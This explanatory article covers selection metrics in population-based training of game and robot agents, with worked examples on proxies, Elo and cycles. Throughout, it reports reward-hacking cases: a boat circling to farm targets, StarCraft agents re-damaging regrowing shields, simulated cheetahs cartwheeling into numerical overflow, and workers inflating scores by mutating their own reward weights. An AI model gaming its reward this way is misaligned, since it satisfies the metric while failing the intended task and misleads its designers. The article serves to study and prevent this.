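# Choosing the Selection Metric in Population-Based Training of Game and Reinforcement-Learning Agents

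## What selection does in population-based training

Population-based training trains many copies of a neural network side by side and periodically replaces weak copies with altered copies of strong ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way of tuning hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that control how a network learns but that learning itself does not change. The method ranks the copies by a number called the selection metric (some papers call it the fitness or the meta-objective). The choice of metric is not obvious for agents that play games or control robots, since there are usually several plausible scores and they do not always rank the same agent first.

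Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its environment (the current frame of a video game, say), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, whose weights determine the agent's behaviour. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, and the value J(π) of a policy π is its average return. The learning algorithm changes the weights in small steps that seem to increase J. The designers' purpose affects learning only through the reward. The intended skill is what the designers want the agent to do, such as finish a boat race, whether or not the reward captures it.

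### The loop

Each member of the population is a worker with its own weights θ and hyperparameters h. Jaderberg and colleagues build the loop from five operations, which each worker runs without waiting for the others.

*Step* is one gradient update of θ under the worker's current h. *Eval* then measures the worker's performance, p, which is the selection metric. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last change for a useful comparison; in the game experiments, the threshold was between 1 million and 10 million agent steps. Once a worker is ready, *exploit* compares its p with those of the rest of the population. Under truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20 percent copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random worker in the top 20 percent, while workers above the bottom 20 percent continue unchanged. (In a simpler variant, the binary tournament,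 a worker is compared with one other chosen at random and copies it if the other's score is better.) After a copy, *explore* changes the new hyperparameters, either by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2 or by drawing a new value from the original range, and training resumes. At the end, the procedure returns the worker with the highest p, so the metric determines the final agent as well as which workers are copied during training.

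Population-based training differs from ordinary hyperparameter search because it copies weights between workers. A random search trains many networks independently and keeps the best one. In population-based training, a copied worker inherits everything its parent has learned, and the explore step changes only the hyperparameters. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) writes the update as θ′ = θ\*, h′ = h\* + σξ, where θ is the weights, h is the hyperparameters, the starred values belong to the chosen parent, and ξ is random noise of strength σ. Selection therefore acts on learned behaviour as well as on hyperparameters. If one worker finds a trick that raises the metric, others can inherit it without having to discover it themselves. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as a benefit, because when one worker gets lucky in exploring its environment, the workers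 that copy it benefit too. Bad habits can spread in the same way. When Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of the workers in an Atari run and an image-generation run, they found that every final worker in each run descended from a single initial one.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying weights alone and hyperparameters alone to see how much of the improvement comes from copied behaviour and how much from better settings. They used 20 workers on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks. Copying both gave the best score on three of the four levels. They also report some gain from copying weights alone, but the evidence is mixed. Weights-only copying scored higher than random search on two levels (56.0 against 42.6 on one) and lower on the other two (56.3 against 77.4 on one).

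In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of selection more cleanly. They gave 32 agents identical, fixed hyperparameters on simulated robot-control tasks, so selection could act only on differences in what the agents had learned. Copying weights between agents beat training 32 agents independently on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but it could also do worse, which Doulazmi and colleagues attributed to a loss of diversity from frequent copying.

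### Three scores

A worker's "score" can mean three different things. The training reward (in supervised learning, the training loss) supplies the gradient that changes the weights. The selection metric determines which workers copy which others. The final evaluation is the figure researchers report after the run.

In the 2017 translation experiment, the training objective, the selection metric and the reported result were all different. Gradient descent trained each English-to-German model on an ordinary loss. Selection used BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, on one set of sentences, and the reported result was BLEU on another set. Gradient descent usually cannot optimise BLEU directly, but selection can because it only compares scores. Against a heavily tuned baseline, population-based training raised BLEU from 23.71 to 24.23 on the selection set and from 22.30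 to 22.65 on the test set. The test gain was about two thirds of the selection gain. Some shrinkage is expected, because selection favours models that happen to do well on the sentences it uses.

For image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues selected on a different measure from the one they reported. Both were versions of the Inception score, which uses a trained classifier to rate generated images, but each version used a different classifier. They said they did this because selecting on the reported version might overfit the models to it. The selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80, and the reported score rose slightly more, from 6.45 to 6.89.

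The reinforcement-learning experiments separate training, selection and reporting much less. Eval used the last ten episode rewards from training, and the main reported result was the best worker's score on the same levels, rescaled against human performance. On DeepMind Lab, this score rose from 93 percent of the human level with random search to 106 percent with population-based training, using the same number of workers. That is a real gain in reward, but reward was used for all three purposes, so a flaw in it would not have shown up in the results.

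The selection metric can also be a list of scores. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019), the system can compare these scores in order of priority or require the winner to be better on every one.

### Q and Q-hat

Jaderberg and colleagues distinguish the objective used for training from the measure used for selection. Gradient steps can increase Q̂ (Q-hat), a surrogate for Q, the performance measure one cares about, which eval computes. Q need not be differentiable or the same function as Q̂, but the two should be correlated.

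Their toy example has two weights and a known answer:

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

The maximum of Q is 1.2, at θ = (0, 0). Training starts at (0.9, 0.9), where Q = 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42. The learner can follow the gradient of Q̂ but not of Q, and it is not given the setting h = [1, 1], which would make the two identical.

A single worker with h = [1, 0] has the surrogate 1.2 − θ₀², which does not depend on θ₁. Gradient steps therefore shrink θ₀ towards zero and leave θ₁ at 0.9. Q̂ reaches its maximum of 1.2, but Q stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. A worker with h = [0, 1] shrinks θ₁ instead and ends with the same Q, so a search that tries both settings and keeps the better one also ends at 0.39.

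The two workers now compare their true Q every four steps, and the weaker one copies the weights of the stronger. With a step size of 0.05, each update shrinks the active coordinate by a tenth. For simplicity, each worker keeps its own h throughout.

| Steps | Worker A, h = [1, 0] | Worker B, h = [0, 1] | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.90), Q = −0.42 | (0.90, 0.90), Q = −0.42 | none |
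| 4 | (0.59, 0.90), Q = 0.04 | (0.90, 0.59), Q = 0.04 | tie; let B copy A |
| 8 | (0.39, 0.90), Q = 0.24 | (0.59, 0.59), Q = 0.50 | A copies B |
| 12 | (0.39, 0.59), Q = 0.70 | (0.59, 0.39), Q = 0.70 | tie |

After eight steps, worker B has passed the ceiling of 0.39 because it copied A's progress on θ₀ and added its own on θ₁. Neither surrogate contains enough information to reach the optimum. Selection adds the missing information by measuring Q at intervals and keeping the weights that scored well. In the original experiment, the copying worker also perturbs its update direction slightly, and the pair converges to the optimum. Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying accounted for most of the gain and perturbation for a small remainder.

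That proportion depends on the set-up. Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for an open-source software library, reruns the example with slightly different constants and copies h along with θ. A worker with h = [1, 0] and no selection again finished at 0.39. With selection on Q, both workers ended within a ten-thousandth of 1.2, but only after explore had mutated h. The first mutation multiplied an h₀ of zero by 1.2, which left it at zero. The second drew new values of about 0.92 and 0.63, and the worker that received them soon took the lead.

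The 2017 notation uses Q both for the thing one cares about and for the number that eval returns. These are the same in the toy example, so the experimenter can read Q exactly. In practice nobody can, because metrics such as BLEU for translation quality or win rate for football skill are only stand-ins. Someone choosing a metric for a game has to distinguish the intended skill from its measurable stand-in, and then ask how the stand-in could fail to reflect that skill.

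### Gameable proxies

A selection metric is a gameable proxy if workers can raise it, by learning or by mutation, without improving the intended skill. An agent can learn behaviour that scores well but is useless. The explore step can also raise the score without improving play by mutating a worker's settings, which in some systems include its own reward weights.

The nearest formal notion comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They take two reward functions, which one can think of as the proxy and the true reward, with values J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

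J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy value but decreases the true value. The definition requires both changes to be strict, so the pair can still be unhackable if the proxy rises while the true value stays flat.

Their cleaning robot shows the difference. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no strict reversal is possible, so the pair is unhackable. Yet a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 while the true value stays at 1, so the proxy is gameable by the definition above. The broader definition suits selection better, because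 a metric that rises while skill stays the same is no longer a useful guide.

The formal notion is also more demanding in another way. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set contains an open region, as the set of all stochastic policies does, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they order all the policies identically or one of them is constant on the set. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in theory. They add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never come near the policies that the two functions order differently. Gameability concerns which policies workers can reach with their learning algorithm and mutations, which theory alone will not determine.

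The result is milder for finite sets of policies, where there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A single exploit step compares only a finite number of workers, so a flawed metric can rank all of them correctly. After a few million more training steps, the workers have different policies, and the same metric may rank them incorrectly.

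Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the strict definition too restrictive to be useful in practice. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and say that hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlated well with short commutes under normal driving. Optimising it produced cars that blocked the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. The correlation had held only for the kind of driving on which they had measured it. Selection also moves a population away from its initial behaviour, so a metric's accuracy on the first workers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the last ones.

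The best-known game example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This was a single agent, but in a population selected by game score, the exploit step would have copied the circling agent's weights over those of agents that were racing.

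Three kinds of metric are common. The first is the training reward itself, which requires no extra measurement but passes any flaws it has on to selection. The second rates workers by their results against one another, using win rates or Elo ratings, which are fitted to match results so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. This standard shifts as the population changes. The third measures performance on opponents or tasks kept out of training, such as frozen agents, scripted bots or a validation set of levels, and is only as good as the match between those tests and the intended skill.

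## Selecting on the training reward

The training reward is the easiest selection metric to obtain, because the learning algorithm already records it. It can also be a sound metric if every worker trains in the same environment with the same reward function. A mutation can then change how a worker learns but not how its play is scored, so a higher average return means better play, at least as measured by the environment's reward.

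### One fixed score

Jaderberg and colleagues selected on a fixed environment score in all three of their game experiments. They compared population-based training to a random search with the same number of workers and training steps. The scores below are for the best worker, as a percentage of human performance, averaged over levels or games.

| Environment | Workers | Settings tuned | Random search | Population-based training |
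|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | learning rate, entropy cost, unroll length | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | learning rate, entropy cost, intrinsic-reward weight | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | learning rate | 36 | 39 |

(The entropy cost controls how strongly training encourages varied actions. The unroll length is the number of steps the network runs before each update.)

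For Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues used the truncation selection described earlier. They also considered a rule in which a worker compares its last ten episode rewards with those of a randomly chosen worker. The comparison uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its random error. The worker copies the other only if the other's average is higher and the difference is statistically significant.

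Suppose two workers average 100 and 110 points, each with a standard deviation of 20 over ten episodes. The standard error of the difference is √(20²/10 + 20²/10) ≈ 8.9, so the test statistic is 10/8.9 ≈ 1.1. A conventional 5 percent test requires about 2, so the weaker worker would keep its own weights. Truncation selection doesn't test whether the difference is significant, so it would copy the stronger worker's weights to the weaker one if they were in the top and bottom fifths of the population.

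The gains were uneven. On DeepMind Lab, population-based training did better on 12 of the 15 levels, with one tie and two slight losses. One of the larger gains, from 114 to 149, came on a maze where the agent must memorise a goal's location. On StarCraft II it did better on five of the six mini-games. On Atari the results depended heavily on population size. With ten workers, population-based training trailed random search on Amidar (1,511 points against 1,742) and slightly on Ms. Pac-Man. With 20 or more it led on all four games, and with 80 it raised the Ms. Pac-Man score from 6,506 to 9,001. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the poor results of small populations to greedy selection, which can get stuck when there are too few workers to maintain alternatives.

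The Atari agents learn partly from an intrinsic reward that their own network generates, and the explore step could change the weight of that reward. Selection compared episode rewards from the game, so a worker that gave its intrinsic reward more weight rose in the ranking only if it also played better.

### When workers change their own reward

Some later systems mutate a worker's entire internal reward, including the weights on events such as picking up a flag or running towards a ball. The Capture the Flag and simulated-football projects, described in later sections, both select on a separate objective, which they need for the reason shown by the toy function in the previous section.

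Here h stands for a worker's reward weights and Q̂ for the reward it trains on. At the starting point (0.9, 0.9), a worker with h = [1, 0] has Q̂ = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Changing h to [0.1, 0] without changing the network raises Q̂ to 1.2 − 0.081 = 1.119, while the true score Q stays at −0.42. Setting h = [0, 0] gives 1.2, the highest value Q̂ can take without negative weights. It also makes the gradient zero everywhere, so the worker stops learning.

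Four gradient updates, with the same step size of 0.05 as before, make matters worse:

| Reward weights h | Q̂ at the start | Q̂ after 4 updates | Q after 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| [0.1, 0] | 1.12 | 1.13 | −0.36 |
| [0, 0] | 1.20 | 1.20 | −0.42 |

Ranking the workers by Q̂ reverses their ranking by Q, so the exploit step would replace the only worker making real progress with a copy of one that has stopped learning. The ordinary explore step can bring the weights close to zero, since ten multiplications by 0.8 reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.11, and selection on Q̂ favours each reduction. Negative weights would be worse. With h = [−1, 0], the starting score is 2.01, and each update pushes θ₀ further from zero, so Q̂ rises without limit as Q falls.

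The same thing happens with ordinary game rewards. Suppose a worker's reward is a weighted sum of events, with weight wₖ on event k, and let fₖ(π) be the average number of times that policy π produces event k in an episode. Ignoring discounting, its value is

J_w(π) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(π).

Multiplying every weight by a positive constant c gives J_cw(π) = c J_w(π). This does not change the order of the policies, but it multiplies the worker's reported score by c. If scores are positive, selection will therefore favour large weights. For example, a worker that collects eight items at 1.5 points each scores 12 and beats one that collects ten items at 1 point each. If scores are negative because the reward consists mostly of penalties, selection will favour weights close to zero.

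Forcing the weights to sum to one prevents a mutation from raising the score by scaling up every weight, but a mutation can still raise it by shifting weight to more frequent events. Suppose a football agent averages 0.5 goals and 40 touches of the ball per match. With a weight of 0.9 on goals and 0.1 on touches, it scores 4.45. If a mutation swaps the two weights, it scores 36.05 without playing any differently, and it will then train mainly to touch the ball.

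Selection should therefore not use a quantity whose scale it can change, and the football example shows that the same applies to the relative weights. Workers can train with mutated weights, but the selection metric has to use the same fixed formula for every worker.

Researchers can break this rule without setting out to evolve rewards. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, tuned nine settings for simulated robots, including a reward multiplier that could range from 0.05 to 20. Such a multiplier can be worth tuning because it affects the size of the learning updates. They judged workers on the unmodified task score, so the multiplier did not distort the comparison. If they had used the scaled reward, two identical policies could have differed in score by a factor of 400.

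The search also covered the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.9 to 0.9999. An agent that earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 952 with 0.9999. Selection should therefore use the plain sum of rewards, or at least the same discount factor for every agent.

### Rewards that depend on the opponent

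In a competitive game, all the workers may share one reward function, but the opponent is part of the environment. According to *ELO Rating System*, a documentation page from the game-engine company Unity, cumulative reward may not be a meaningful measure of progress in such games because it depends entirely on the opponent's skill.

Suppose the winner of a match receives +1 and the loser −1, with no draws. An agent that wins with probability p has an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In Unity's example of a mismatch, the stronger player wins 85 percent of the time and averages 0.70 per match. Against an equal, the same player would average zero. Ranking by raw reward can therefore favor workers that face weaker opponents. A worker that wins 60 percent of its matches against weak opponents averages 0.2, and will replace a worker that wins 45 percent against much stronger ones and averages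 −0.1.

Raw reward also doesn't show whether the population as a whole is improving. When the workers play only one another, the two rewards in every match sum to zero, so the population's average reward is zero throughout training. On a fixed DeepMind Lab level, a flat reward curve suggests that learning has stalled, but here the average would stay flat even if every worker went from random play to mastery. If all the workers play the same opponents, their rewards become comparable again, and ranking by reward is then equivalent to ranking by win rate.

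### Farming the shaping terms

Many rewards include shaping terms, which give points for intermediate achievements because an untrained agent reaches the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Sharing one set of shaping terms among all workers satisfies the rule about scale, but a worker can still earn those points while neglecting the goal.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers. One concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields over time, so the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

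Suppose that killing an enemy earns 150 points in all and that each regrown shield is worth 40. A worker that repeats the cycle five times collects 200 points without winning the battle, so it outranks a worker that simply wins. Subtracting points when shields regrow would remove the gain, because each full cycle would then sum to zero. The agents in this case came from ordinary reinforcement learning. In a population, selection on the same shaped reward would not have worked against them, whereas selection on battles won would have.

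The problem also appears at the top of a ranking, where the exploit step selects parents. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending.

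Removing the shaping terms is not always enough. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping in which rewards rose. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that the agents were running out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently. The reward measured the right outcome, but the built-in AI was producing it. The researchers fixed this by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

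### Flaws in the simulator

The clearest case in which such a flaw arose in automatic tuning comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal that should run to the right as fast as possible in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agents learn a model of how the body moves and use it to plan their actions. The reward was essentially forward speed, and no mutation could change it. Selection used the average return of the three most recent trials, each 1,000 steps long.

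Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel, which let them move much faster than running. In some runs their speed grew until the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. When population-based training tuned the settings for learning the model, the top five workers reached an average return of around 50,000. In a parallel experiment that tuned the planner, agents that ran without cartwheeling ended with returns near 10,000.

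How far this counts as gaming depends on the intended skill. Every cartwheel is a failure if the designers want a running gait, but if they only want speed, it is a legitimate discovery until the physics breaks down. In their blog post on the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the solution exploitative. They also point out that MuJoCo scores had become a proxy for real-world performance, where no robot could benefit from a numerical overflow.

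Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with backtracking, in which workers can return to a checkpoint from before a sharp drop in performance. When this variant tuned the planner, the whole population learned to run fast and none learned to roll. A cheetah has to stumble before it can roll, and stumbling lowers the return, so backtracking removed the stumbling workers before rolling could raise their return. This was luck, because both variants selected on the same return, and backtracking would just as readily have removed a desirable gait that began with a temporary drop in return.

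Copying probably helped the roll spread. Zhang and colleagues suggest that population-based training did so well on this task partly because the exploit step passes on good trajectories. In their system, this step normally copies a worker's recorded experience as well as its weights. When they stopped copying the experience, the score of the top five workers fell by 25 percent in the planner experiment and by 75 percent in the model-learning experiment.

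Selection can exploit physical loopholes even without reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up transistors, scoring each circuit on whether it produced a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit got a near-perfect score without oscillating stably. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals looked steady over the two milliseconds of output that the scoring function sampled.

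More recent cases come from training on a fixed reward, without copying between workers. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26. Here the designers wanted to find exploits so that they could fix them. The reward function included a term for goals and shaping terms for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. All twenty independent runs ended in one of two patterns. Nine used a snap shot from the left of the goal, and eleven used a backhand from the right.

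Fuchs and colleagues then trained agents one after another and withheld the reward for any goal scored with an earlier agent's type of shot from within two metres of that agent's position. On its first use, this method found six strategies that matched exploits human playtesters had already discovered, whereas training on the unchanged reward had kept finding the same two weaknesses. A population selected on that reward would probably also narrow to a few strategies, so a designer should not take agreement among all the workers as evidence that their strategy is sound.

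The risk is greater when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines policies trained in such simulators for the walking robot ANYmal D. The simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulation. The simulators were accurate on held-out recordings of normal walking, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows of training data contained a fall. The failed policies had moved into situations that the recordings did not cover. Their predicted states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy supplied by the simulator's original developers. Selection on return inside such a simulator would have ranked these policies by how well they avoided falls, which the simulator could hardly predict.

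## Selecting on Elo or win rate within the population

In a competitive game, one can rank workers by their results against each other instead of by training reward. Win rate, counting a draw as half a win, is fair only if the workers face equally strong opponents, which is also true of raw reward, and there is rarely time for every worker in a large population to play every other. Elo ratings correct for the strength of the opponents.

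### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points 76 percent and 400 points 91 percent. After a match, the rating moves towards the result:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p̂ᵢⱼ),

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K, usually 16 or 32, sets how far a single match can move a rating. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that this is a step of gradient descent on the error of the prediction.

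Suppose a worker rated 1300 plays one rated 1200, with K = 32. The formula gives the higher-rated worker a 64 percent chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 11.5 points, and the ratings become 1311.5 and 1188.5. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points, and the ratings become 1279.5 and 1220.5. An upset moves the ratings further than an expected result does. The Capture the Flag project, described in the next section, applies the same idea to teams.

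With enough matches, Elo ratings settle where each worker's predicted total score equals its actual total. If every worker has played every other equally often, Elo and win rate therefore rank them in the same order, and the choice between the two matters only when the schedule is uneven. Any fault of the average win rate as a selection metric is thus also a fault of Elo.

### Ratings in a closed population

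Like the average reward, the average win rate can't change in a population that plays only itself, where it is always 50 percent. The average Elo rating has the same limitation. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every worker's rating doesn't affect them, and Balduzzi and colleagues fix the sum of the ratings at zero. Elo updates preserve the sum of the ratings because the loser loses exactly as many points as the winner gains. If 30 workers start at 1200, their average will still be 1200 after a billion steps.

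Copying can even move the average rating without any change in play. If ten workers average 1200 and the one rated 1000 copies the one rated 1400 and inherits its rating, the average rises by 40 points before any worker plays another match.

None of this affects the exploit step, which uses only the workers' ranking. But a rating curve can mislead anyone who reads it as a learning curve. Measuring progress requires evaluating the population against fixed opponents, such as the anchor opponents described in a later section, or with a test from outside the game.

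*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway et al., 2026) takes the second approach. Its workers are adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to one frozen language model. Four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. A teacher's reward rises with its student's failure rate, but is zero if the student never succeeds. Every ten steps, altered copies or combinations of highly rated adapters replace the lowest-rated quarter of each group. The ratings come from TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Selection uses a lower confidence bound on the rating, so a few lucky results do not give an adapter a high rank.

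The lead in the ratings passed back and forth between teachers and students, and the students' success rate rose and fell. This pattern could equally have been progress or cycling without improvement, but benchmarks outside the population showed progress. The population averaged 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and 69.8 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 17.3 and 59.4 for a single model that set its own problems. The single model had looked better during training, with a nearly perfect success rate, because it had learned to set itself easy problems.

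It is less clear how much of the gain came from selection. One teacher paired with one student already beat the single model on most benchmarks, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues think separating the two roles was the main cause.

### Elo cannot represent a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues identify two problems with Elo. The first is that a single number per player can represent skill only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C. In a population with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for every match, even though each result is certain.

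Their real example comes from Go. They fitted ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. Three of these programs form a cycle, including an AlphaGo version that relies on its value network, which judges positions, and another that relies on its policy network, which proposes moves. The table gives the probability that the first-named program wins.

| Match | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
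|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v. policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network v. Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen v. value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Its predictions put the policy network about 60 points above the value network and the value network slightly less than that above Zen, so the policy network leads Zen by about 120. To fit the actual results, the value network would have to be rated above the policy network, the policy network above Zen, and Zen above the value network, which is impossible.

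In general, Elo can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for every three players i, j and k,

log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0.

Each term is the logarithm of the odds in one match. In a cycle all three are positive, so they cannot sum to zero.

Selecting by Elo can therefore replace a worker's weights with those of an opponent it usually beats. If these three programs were workers and the exploit step compared their Elo ratings, the value-network version would copy the policy-network version, which it beats 70 percent of the time.

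### Copies change the ranking

The second problem is that adding copies of an opponent changes an agent's Elo rating, raising it if the agent beats that opponent and lowering it if the agent loses. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training, where the exploit step routinely creates such copies.

Suppose 30 workers play rock-paper-scissors, each always making the same choice. Five play rock, five paper and twenty scissors, perhaps because scissors did well earlier. Each worker plays the other 29 once:

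- A rock worker beats 20 scissors, draws with 4 rocks and loses to 5 papers. It scores 22/29 ≈ 0.76.
- A paper worker beats 5 rocks, draws with 4 papers and loses to 20 scissors. It scores 7/29 ≈ 0.24.
- A scissors worker beats 5 papers, draws with 19 scissors and loses to 5 rocks. It scores 14.5/29 = 0.50.

Rock comes out far ahead, although it is no better than the other two strategies. Elo ratings fitted to these results put rock about 210 points above scissors and scissors about 210 points above paper. They predict that rock will beat paper 92 percent of the time, but paper always wins.

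Suppose that in each round the six lowest-scoring workers copy the highest-scoring strategy, which is a simplified form of truncation selection. At least two workers always use each strategy, to represent how exploration keeps rediscovering abandoned ones.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scores (rock, paper, scissors) | Strategy copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.76, 0.24, 0.50 | rock |
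| 1 | 11 | 2 | 17 | 0.76, 0.40, 0.34 | rock |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.24 | rock |
| 3 | 23 | 2 | 5 | 0.55, 0.81, 0.14 | paper |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.40, 0.81, 0.29 | paper |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.50 | paper |
| 6 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 0.19, 0.60, 0.71 | scissors |
| 7 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 0.29, 0.40, 0.81 | scissors |
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.71 | scissors |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.71, 0.19, 0.60 | rock |

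After nine rounds, twenty workers play scissors again and selection is about to copy rock again. Selection replaced low scorers with high scorers in every round, as intended, but the population is no harder to beat than at the start. In a real run, learning would drive the same cycle, because each worker is rewarded for beating what the others currently play.

Without the two protected workers, the outcome is no better. The first round removes all five workers that play paper, because paper scores worst in a population with many scissors players. After four more rounds, every worker plays rock. They all score 0.50 against one another but would lose to a newcomer that plays paper, the strategy they most needed to practise against.

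Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found the same sensitivity in a variant of the game in which both players lose points if they make the same choice. They filled populations with many different mixtures of the three strategies and ranked the mixtures by average payoff. When the mixtures were spread evenly, those closest to pure rock came first. When most of the mixtures were close to paper, scissors came first. Changing the make-up of the population can put any of the three first.

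### When skill is mostly transitive

The same metric works well if better players beat worse players largely regardless of style. Suppose a population of 30 workers contains experts, intermediates and novices, with 200 Elo points between neighbouring levels, and each worker again plays the other 29. An expert beats an intermediate 76 percent of the time and a novice 91 percent.

| Population | Expert's score | Intermediate's score | Novice's score |
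|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts, 5 intermediates, 20 novices | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 20 experts, 5 intermediates, 5 novices | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Copying changes the players' scores but not their ranking, because an expert does at least as well as an intermediate against every opponent and so has the higher average in any mix. Each exploit step therefore replaces a weaker player with a stronger one, and the population improves. The expert's score still falls from 0.83 to 0.62 even though its play hasn't changed, so a worker's win rate is again a poor record of its progress.

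Most real games lie between these two examples. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any table of log-odds splits into a transitive part, made up of differences between ratings, and a cyclic part, which the ratings do not capture. Elo loses little when the cyclic part is small, but when it is large, the ranking depends heavily on which agents happen to be in the population.

### Multidimensional Elo

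Balduzzi and colleagues propose a separate remedy for each problem. For cycles, they extend Elo by giving each player a short list of numbers in addition to its rating. In the simplest version the list is a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the prediction becomes

p̂ᵢⱼ = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ),

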